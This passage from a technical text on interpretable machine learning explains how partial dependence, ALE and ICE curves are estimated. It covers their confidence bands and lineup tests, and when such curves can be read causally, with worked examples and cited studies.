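Computing PD curves from the training rows caused no measurable harm. For example, the tuned XGBoost model with 10,000 rows from the first formula had a bias of 0.414 for *x*₁ with training rows, 0.420 with held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. A likely reason is that a PD curve never uses the rows' outcomes, and at nearly every grid value the altered row is no longer a row the model was trained on. Permutation importance, which measures prediction errors, is more sensitive to the choice of rows.

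The strategies did differ in variance. The table gives the variance of the curve for *x*₁ in the second formula, with XGBoost and 1,250 rows.

| Curve and model | Training rows | Held-out fifth | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PD, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |

The held-out fifth is the worst choice in every row. Cross-validation nearly halves the variance of the overfitted model's PD curve, because averaging five models cancels some of the noise each has fitted. For tuned models, cross-validation makes little difference.

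A drawback of cross-validation, not shown in the table, is that the averaged curve comes from five models, none of which is the one the analyst will use. When models overfit, this curve is a better estimate of the true relationship, but an analyst who wants to know what the final model does should plot that model.

These results come from low-dimensional data and two kinds of model. Heiß and colleagues also leave open what happens when the rows used for the curve come from a different population from the training data.

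### Errors that come from the model

The choice of rows contributed little to the largest PD errors for the first formula. The true PD curve for *x*₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1, and its variance over the data is about 1. With 1,250 rows and the held-out strategy, the tuned XGBoost's curve had a mean squared error of 0.30, of which 0.29 was squared bias. The tuned GAM, whose form matches the formula, had an error of 0.009. With 10,000 rows, XGBoost's error was still 0.18.

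The same XGBoost models had much smaller errors on ALE. Their error for *x*₁, measured against the true ALE curve, was 0.047 with 1,250 rows and 0.005 with 10,000. Extrapolation probably explains the difference, since the ALE curve mostly avoids it.

### Why ALE needs more rows

ALE averages the prediction changes within each interval separately, so each average uses only a fraction of the rows. If *K* intervals hold equal numbers of rows, the estimation variance grows with *K*/*n*. As with PD, this variance comes only from interactions, except for some that arises because the number of rows in each interval changes from sample to sample.

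The held-out fifth of 1,250 rows is 250 rows, an average of 2.5 for each of about 100 intervals, so about 8 intervals would be empty. Empty intervals bias the curve, and cross-validation does not remove this bias, because each of the five curves also comes from only 250 rows. With the tuned GAM and the first formula, the error of the ALE curve for *x*₁ was 0.002 with the training rows, 0.015 with the held-out fifth and 0.010 with cross-validation. The training rows are therefore often the best choice for ALE on small data sets.

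Heiß and colleagues also measured the estimation error alone by computing the plots from the true formulas, with samples from 10 to a million rows. For a feature with interactions, the PD error fell roughly as 1/*n*, while the ALE error was closer to *K*/*n* in small samples and approached 1/*n* in large ones. For a feature without interactions, the PD error was negligible at every sample size, and the ALE error dropped sharply once there were as many rows as intervals.

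### Bands from one fixed model

A confidence band can show how uncertain the curve is, but which uncertainty it covers depends on how the analyst computed it. The simplest method keeps the model fixed. At each grid value, it divides the standard deviation of the ICE curves' heights by the square root of the number of rows to get a standard error, then draws the band about two standard errors above and below the PD curve. Resampling the rows and recomputing the curve with the same model gives nearly the same band. Okoli found that two Python packages for ALE, ALEPython and scikit-explain, use this kind of resampling.

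Such a band covers only the estimation variance. Heiß and colleagues computed the PD curve of *x*₂ in the first formula from 250 held-out rows. For the overfitted XGBoost, the total variance was 0.242, of which estimation variance made up only 0.002. A band from one fixed model would therefore be about a tenth as wide as it should be, and for the tuned XGBoost about a sixth. Averaging over more rows narrows the band further but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the model.

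For ALE, estimation variance can instead account for most of the total variance. With the same overfitted model and 250 rows, it was 0.49 out of a total of 0.53 for *x*₁.

### Bands from refitted models

To include the model variance, the analyst has to fit the model again. Cook, Modig and Palmer (2024), in *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Marginal Effects and Shapley Values*, use the bootstrap, a standard way to imitate new samples from the population:

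1. Draw rows from the data at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original.
2. Fit a new model to this sample.
3. Compute its PD curve on a fixed grid.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the curves at each grid value to draw the band.

A test of the bootstrap used a linear regression of log house prices on about 2,900 sales in Ames, Iowa. The slope of a linear model's PD curve is its coefficient, so the bootstrap should reproduce the usual standard errors, and it nearly did. Each additional fireplace raised the predicted price by about 6%. The standard error of this effect on the log scale was 0.0060 from the usual formula and 0.0064 from the bootstrap.

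One study found that, for a support vector machine, each extra square foot of lot adds less value as lots grow. Beyond about 15,000 square feet, the band around the slope of the PD curve includes zero. For tree-based models, the slopes were too erratic to be useful, so the study suggests plotting the PD curve itself.

ALE's intervals come from the data, so each bootstrap sample would have different intervals and the curves could not be combined. Okoli therefore sets the intervals once from the full data set.

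Refitting the model on each bootstrap sample can change the conclusions. Okoli fitted a GAM to average mathematics scores in 160 schools and computed two sets of bands, each from 100 bootstrap samples. With the model fixed, only the students' mean socioeconomic status had wide bands, but refitting made the bands much wider for most features. Okoli considers refitting mandatory when a data set is too small to split into training and test parts. For a larger data set of diamond prices, Okoli keeps the model fixed, so those bands leave out the model variance.

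Molnar and colleagues average the curves of the refitted models and draw a band around the average. If each model were fitted to new data, the variance of the average of *m* curves would be the variance between the curves divided by *m*. But models refitted on resampled data share many of their rows, so their errors are similar and averaging removes less of the error. Dividing by *m* therefore makes the band too narrow, and more refits make it narrower still without adding information.

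Their correction replaces 1/*m* with 1/*m* + *n*₂/*n*₁, where *n*₁ is the number of rows used for fitting and *n*₂ the number left over. With *m* = 15 refits, each on 63.2% of the rows, the factor rises from 0.07 to 0.65, so the band becomes about three times as wide.

The experiments used a linear and a non-linear formula with linear models, decision trees and random forests, and each ran 10,000 times. A 95% band should contain its target 95% of the time. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages for PD across all the settings.

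| Data for the 15 models | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 38–59% | 86–98% |
| Random 63.2% of the rows | 33–51% | 80–95% |
| New data for every model | 95% | not needed |

The correction helps greatly, but the bands are still often too narrow. Molnar and colleagues recommend about 15 refits. The bootstrap in the Ames study avoids the problem with *m* because it uses the spread of the individual curves rather than the error of their average.

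Some models, such as linear regression, provide their own estimate of model variance, but bands built from it leave out the estimation variance. In another of Molnar and colleagues' simulations, such bands for a correctly specified linear model contained the true PD curve only 34% or 35% of the time. Centring would remove the missing error, which only shifts the curve up or down because a linear model has no interactions.

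Molnar and colleagues used a random forest to predict heart disease from the records of 918 patients, and plotted the average prediction by age in an M plot, a conditional version of PD. For a single forest, the curve rises with age and has a bump around 50. After 15 refits, the rise remains, but the bump is smoother and the band wider, so at least part of the bump came from how that one forest was fitted.

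### What even a good band leaves out

Bands from refitted models do not account for model bias. The target in the table above is the average curve the learning algorithm would produce, which may differ from the true curve. If every refitted model makes the same mistake, their curves agree and the band is narrow.

The tuned XGBoost in Heiß and colleagues' first setting had a narrow band around a biased curve. With 1,250 rows, the standard deviation of its PD curve for *x*₁ was about 0.11, so a band of two standard deviations extends 0.22 to either side. The average curve was typically 0.54 away from the true line. An analyst with real data would see the narrow band but have no true line to compare it with. Fitting a different kind of model can help, because if two curves have narrow bands but lie far apart, at least one of the models is biased. If the curves agree, both models may still be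 biased.

The bands described here also apply to one grid value at a time, so a 95% band can miss the target somewhere along the curve much more often than 5% of the time.

### Hiding the real plot among 19 others

A band around the average does not show whether the ICE curves differ from one another more than they would without an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues check this with a lineup test, named after the police procedure in which a witness has to pick out a suspect:

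1. Fit an additive model, the sum of a function of the plotted feature and a function of all the others.
2. Take this model's errors, shuffle them or flip their signs at random, and add them to its predictions. The result is an artificial set of outcomes in which the plotted feature has no interactions.
3. Fit the original kind of model to the artificial outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat until there are 19 artificial plots, and put the real one among them at a random position.
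5. Ask a viewer which plot looks different.

If the real data have no interaction, the real plot is similar to the other 19, and the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick is therefore evidence of an interaction at the usual 5% level. The viewer does not need to know statistics or what an interaction would look like.

The test uses the same idea as Friedman and Popescu's comparison for the H-statistic, except that a person judges by eye instead of using a score. Flipping signs keeps the size of each row's error, which matters if some outcomes are noisier than others.

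Goldstein and colleagues think the real plot for the depression trial would stand out even among more than 20. For the effect of pH on white wine, the real plot is one of the two most extreme, and a viewer could easily choose the other one. Goldstein and colleagues call the evidence for an interaction modest in that case.

The 1 in 20 chance holds only if the viewer has not seen the real plot before, so the analyst who made it cannot be the judge. The additive model in step 1 also has to fit well. If it misses a curved effect, the artificial data lack that curve, and the real plot can stand out even without an interaction.

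Choosing which feature to test after looking at the plots weakens the evidence further. Goldstein and colleagues picked pH from the 11 wine features because they found it the most illustrative. If none of the 11 had an interaction and each had its own lineup, the chance of at least one correct pick would be about 43%, assuming the picks are independent. An analyst who tests many features should hide each real plot among more than 19 others, or repeat the test on new data.

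## When a curve can be read as cause and effect

Even a perfectly estimated PD curve can mislead someone who plans to act on it. People who plot a model of wages, illness or house prices often want to know what would happen if someone changed the plotted feature, which is a causal question.

A curve can be read as a causal claim about the model or about the world, and the two are easy to confuse. The claim about the model is that overwriting the input changes the output by the amount the curve shows. This is true by construction, because the program computes its output only from its inputs. Zhao points out that confounding by an unmeasured variable, one that influences both the feature and the outcome, cannot occur when the outcome is the model's own prediction. The claim about the world is that changing the feature itself would change the real outcome by that amount, which the plot's construction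 does not guarantee.

Dassen's *PDP and Causal Interpretation* uses ice cream as an example. People eat more of it on hot days, so a model can predict consumption from temperature or temperature from consumption, and both PD curves rise. Both curves describe their models correctly, but the second does not show cause and effect, because eating more ice cream does not warm the weather.

*Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a more dangerous case. An algorithm trained on data from pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it arose because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would take away the care that kept their risk low.

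### The formula PD shares with causal inference

Causal inference distinguishes between seeing a value and setting it. E[*Y* | *X* = *z*] is the mean outcome among cases that happen to have the value *z*. E[*Y* | do(*X* = *z*)] is the mean outcome if somebody set the feature to *z* in every case. In 1993 the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to calculate the second quantity from data in which nobody intervened, provided that some other measured variables *C* meet certain conditions:

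E[*Y* | do(*X* = *z*)] = the mean of E[*Y* | *X* = *z*, *C*] over the values of *C* in the whole population.

This is the back-door adjustment formula. Zhao and Hastie observed that Friedman's definition of partial dependence, PD(*z*) = E[*f*(*z*, *C*)], has the same form. The two formulas are identical if the model's prediction *f*(*z*, *c*) equals the mean outcome for cases with those values and *C* consists of all the other features. An M plot instead estimates E[*Y* | *X* = *z*].

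The conditions on *C* are called the back-door criterion. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* states them simply: no variable in *C* is a consequence of the feature, and *C* blocks every back-door path. A back-door path is a chain of causal links that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an influence on the feature. Most such paths run through a confounder. A causal reading of a PD curve therefore needs four premises:

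1. The model's predictions are close to the mean outcome for every combination of feature values.
2. The other features account for every confounder.
3. None of the other features is a consequence of the plotted one.
4. Every value of the plotted feature can occur together with every combination of the others.

### How each premise can fail

Suppose a drug shortens hospital stays by two days. A patient's stay in days is 10 + 10*s* − 2*d*, where *s* is 1 for a severe case and *d* is 1 if the patient received the drug. Doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases.

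| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 16 patients | 4 patients |
| No drug | 4 patients | 16 patients |

If a model learns the formula exactly, its PD curve falls from 15 days without the drug to 13 with it, which is the true effect. The next table compares this model with three that each violate one premise.

| Model | PD without drug | PD with drug | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formula | 15 | 13 | −2 |
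| Severity missing from the data | 12 | 16 | +4 |
| Fever on day 3 added as a feature | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Tree with a single split | 14 | 14 | 0 |

Without severity as an input, the model can only compare the patients who got the drug with those who did not. The first group was sicker, so the drug appears to lengthen stays by four days. Data on more patients would not fix this, because the model predicts correctly from the inputs it has.

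The third model fails because it includes a consequence of the drug. Suppose the drug works only by preventing fever. Three-quarters of patients without the drug have a fever on day 3, compared with a quarter of those who get it, and the stay is 7 + 10*s* days plus 4 more with a fever. On average the drug saves two days. But once the model includes severity and fever, adding the drug doesn't improve its predictions, so the PD curve for the drug is flat. Including a consequence of the outcome causes the same problem. If the hospital charges 500 euros a day, a model that includes the final bill can predict the stay perfectly from the bill alone.

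The single-split tree uses only severity and ignores the drug. It still explains 97% of the variation in stays, because severity matters much more than the drug. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that the curve for a minor feature is right.

The fourth premise fails if doctors give the drug to every severe patient and to no mild one. Every stay then lasts 18 days with the drug and 10 without. The formulas 10 + 8*d*, 10 + 8*s* and 10 + 10*s* − 2*d* fit these data equally well, but their PD curves for the drug show effects of +8, 0 and −2 days. Here the extrapolation problem affects a causal conclusion.

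Dassen simulated similar cases with random forests, using 100 to 10,000 rows and three levels of noise, and compared the PD curves with the results of setting the feature in the simulation. When the other feature was a confounder, the curves matched well except at the extremes, where they were too flat. When the feature affected the outcome only through the other feature, the true slope was 1, but the PD curves fell in four of the nine settings. In a third simulation, the feature also had a direct effect, and the true slope was 2. The PD curves rose but were much too flat, and more data made the mismatch worse.

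### Which features to include

Blocking a confounding path does not always require measuring the confounder itself. If severity affects treatment only through a doctor's written assessment, including the assessment as an input is enough to block that path.

Including more features can also introduce bias. Zhao and Hastie give an abstract example, which I illustrate here with a hospital. Suppose patients with higher incomes are more likely to get the drug, an old injury lengthens the stay, and both income and injury make patients more likely to choose a private ward. Among private patients, those with low incomes are then more likely to have an old injury, because income is less likely to explain their choice of ward. Adding the ward to the model therefore creates a link between the drug and the injury. If the ward is also a confounder, the model needs both the ward and either income or injury.

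Randomised experiments such as the depression trial avoid most of these difficulties for the treatment, because it is assigned at random. Randomisation does not reduce the difficulties for the curves of the patients' other features.

### Pollution, distance and fuel economy

Zhao and Hastie tried the causal reading on several public data sets, and they stress that their assumptions about what causes what are subjective.

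Zhao and Hastie plotted home values in the Boston housing data against the concentration of nitrogen oxides. They assumed that pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that those features cover all the confounders. Three different models gave PD curves that were roughly flat up to about 0.67 parts per 10 million and then dropped. In the random forest's ICE plot, all the curves drop at about the same concentration. Zhao and Hastie take this as evidence against an earlier economic analysis, which assumed that the value people place on clean air changes smoothly. The agreement between the models makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because all three consist of decision trees, whose predictions can only change in steps. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a remaining confounder.

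Homes further from Boston's employment centres cost more in the raw data, but the forest's ICE curves mostly fall with distance and are steep only very close to the centres. Both can be right because they can show different effects. The total effect of a feature is the change in the outcome when everything that depends on the feature changes too, while a controlled direct effect is the change when the intermediate features stay fixed. Moving outwards may bring lower crime, which raises prices, and a longer journey to work, which lowers them. Zhao and Hastie argue that location is not a consequence of the other features, so the raw data show its total effect. The ICE curves show its direct effect, with crime and the other features held fixed.

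Data on 398 car models show the same distinction. Japanese cars get the most miles per gallon and American cars the fewest, but American engines are on average more than twice as large as Japanese ones. The predicted differences between countries are small when engine size and the other features are held fixed. Someone who wants to know whether Japanese manufacturers have better fuel-saving technology needs the direct effect, whereas a buyer who wants a car that is cheap to run can use the raw comparison.

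Zhao and Hastie's last example uses 39,797 articles from the news site Mashable and 58 features that predict how often readers share them. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles get up to 30% more shares in the raw data, but the PD curve shows a difference of at most 10%. They treat all the other features as potential confounders because editors usually settle the title late. The 58 recorded features probably don't capture everything that influences both a title and its popularity.

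They conclude that PD and ICE plots can suggest causal hypotheses but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

### Letting the other features respond

*Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2024) addresses a question between the two causal claims: how would the model's prediction change if somebody changed the feature in the world and the other features then responded? Answering it requires a second model, which describes how the features influence one another but need not include the real outcome.

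Suppose a school's funding is half its pupils' parental income, and a fitted model predicts a graduate's salary as parental income plus twice the funding. For a graduate with a parental income of 40 and school funding of 20, in thousands of euros, the prediction is 40 + 2 × 20 = 80. The table shows what happens when parental income changes.

| Parental income | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
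| Prediction with funding kept at 20 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Funding that follows income | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Prediction with that funding | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |

The first row of predictions is the CP curve, which has a slope of 1. Every graduate's curve has the same slope, so the PD curve has it too. The last row has a slope of 2, because each extra thousand euros of income also brings 500 euros of funding, which the salary model multiplies by 2. The total effect on the prediction is therefore 2, of which 1 is direct and 1 comes through funding.

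Loftus and colleagues call the plot of the total effect a total dependence plot. The procedure for each row and grid value is:

1. Use the causal model to work out what the row's other features would be if the plotted feature had the grid value.
2. Run the prediction model on the resulting row.
3. Join the predictions into a curve for each row, and average the curves.

Step 1 keeps whatever is specific to the row. If a school with an income of 40 has funding of 23, which is 3 more than the rule gives, its funding at an income of 50 becomes 28, which is also 3 more than the rule gives.

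The total curve can bend even when the prediction model is linear. If funding rises with the cube of income, the total curve for a linear salary model bends upwards, while its PD curve is a straight line.

The method also helps when features are linked by definition. If a model uses both *x* and *x*² as inputs, a CP curve for *x* changes *x* but keeps the old *x*², which gives an impossible combination. A causal model that only recomputes *x*² from the new *x* solves this. Total curves are also useful for audits. In the example above, an auditor who looked only at the PD curve would miss half of the dependence of predicted salary on family income.

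### PD as a natural direct effect

Loftus and colleagues also prove that a PD plot with its ICE curves is identical to one of their causal plots, the natural direct dependence plot. This plot changes the feature, uses the causal model to update the features that depend on it, and then resets them to their observed values. The resulting row differs from the original only in the plotted feature, just like the rows used to draw an ICE curve. The proof holds for any causal model of the features, even a wrong one, because the reset cancels those updates.

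The theorem requires both plots to use the same prediction model, rows and grid. If the causal model adds random variation when it computes the altered features, the curves agree only on average. The most important limit, which Loftus and colleagues state, is that the result concerns the model's prediction and not necessarily the real outcome. In their simulation, the true direct effect of parental income on salary is negative, but the random forest's PD curve rises. The curve shows the forest's direct effect correctly but has the wrong sign for the real one.

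"Natural" also has a slightly different meaning here than in Pearl's work. In Pearl's definition (*Direct and Indirect Effects*, 2019), the intermediate feature keeps the value it would have had at a chosen starting level of the plotted feature. Loftus and colleagues instead keep each row's observed value. The two definitions can give different results when the model has an interaction.

For example, let the prediction be income × funding, where funding is again half of income, and let half the rows have an income of 2 and the other half 4. Raising income from 2 to 4 raises the prediction by 2 in rows with funding of 1 and by 4 in rows with funding of 2, so the PD curve rises by 3. Pearl's effect is 2, because it keeps funding at 1, the value that goes with an income of 2. The total effect also includes the rise in funding, so it is 4 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 6. Zhao shows that ALE matches Pearl's formula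 for a feature with two values, so ALE also has a causal reading if nothing influences both the plotted feature and the intermediate ones.

### Where the causal model comes from

The choice of causal model can reverse a conclusion. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules. As the level of a protein called PKA rises, the prediction falls in the PD, ALE and SHAP plots but rises in the total dependence plot. The biology of these cells is unusually well studied, and a published diagram shows which molecules influence which. Even so, Loftus and colleagues had to choose the direction of one link themselves to remove a loop from the diagram.

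Most data sets have no such diagram. Algorithms can infer one from the data, but often only in part. For data on breast tumours, the algorithm that Loftus and colleagues used could not determine whether cell size influences cell shape or the reverse. They drew the curves for each direction and for no link between the two, and the total effect of cell shape on the predicted diagnosis depended on which they assumed. Drawing the curves for several plausible causal models, as they recommend, shows how much the results depend on the choice of model, but it does not help if the true model is not among them.

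Sometimes the data cannot distinguish the candidates even in principle. Zhao gives an example with two features, each −1 or +1 at random, and a model that returns the second. If the two are causally unrelated, changing the first does nothing. If the second is instead the product of the first and a hidden random sign, changing the first flips every prediction. The two features are statistically independent in both cases, so the data look the same.

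But the analyst doesn't need a complete causal model. For a total dependence plot, they only need to know how the plotted feature affects the features that depend on it. To read a PD plot as the feature's effect on the real outcome, they need to know which other features to adjust for and which to leave out. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes causal versions of PD plots that average over the features adjusted for, which must account for the common causes of the plotted feature and the outcome.

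People who build models for prediction have little reason to sort features by their causal role. Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available feature with models restricted to features that causally influence the outcome. The unrestricted models predicted better in every task, both on data like the training data and on data from a different setting. But the features that improve a prediction can include consequences of the plotted feature or of the outcome, and using those features prevents a causal reading of the curve.

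*FADO* (2026) describes a neural network that takes a whole data set and estimates, without a prediction model, how the mean outcome would change if somebody changed a feature from one value to another. It does this for every feature at once. Networks of this type learn from data sets that their developers simulate, so their causal assumptions are built into the simulations.

### How careful authors word it

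The name "what-if analysis" suggests cause and effect, so *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* limits it to "the sense of model exploration". It gives the example of a model that predicts lung-cancer patients' survival from their treatment. A CP curve shows how the model's prediction changes if the treatment changes, but only a causal model can show how survival would change. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* also warns that partial dependence shows association, not cause and effect.

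Many authors are less careful about causal claims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers scores like SHAP values, lists causal misreadings from published applied papers, such as the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". Such claims need a separate, explicit causal model.

Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026) show in *TWICE* how hard it is to keep to the cautious wording. They predict hourly wages in Portugal from about 3.4 million yearly records of workers and their firms, and call their PD curves "descriptive summaries", "not causal responses". They apply this caution to a dip in predicted wages during the first months in a job, which they argue is unlikely to be causal because many new employees are on low-paid traineeship contracts.

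For firm size, their wording goes further. Larger firms pay more on average, but the predicted wage hardly changes with size when revenue per worker and the other features stay fixed. Bakirov and colleagues conclude that the higher pay in large firms is "not a direct causal effect of size". Denying an effect is also a causal claim, and the flat curve supports it only if the model has accounted for every confounder. Even then, it would rule out only a direct effect. If growth lets a firm buy better machines that raise revenue per worker, size would raise wages through revenue per worker, which the curve holds fixed. The plot supports the narrower claim that the model predicts about the same wage whatever the firm's size, for firms and workers that are otherwise alike, including in revenue per worker.
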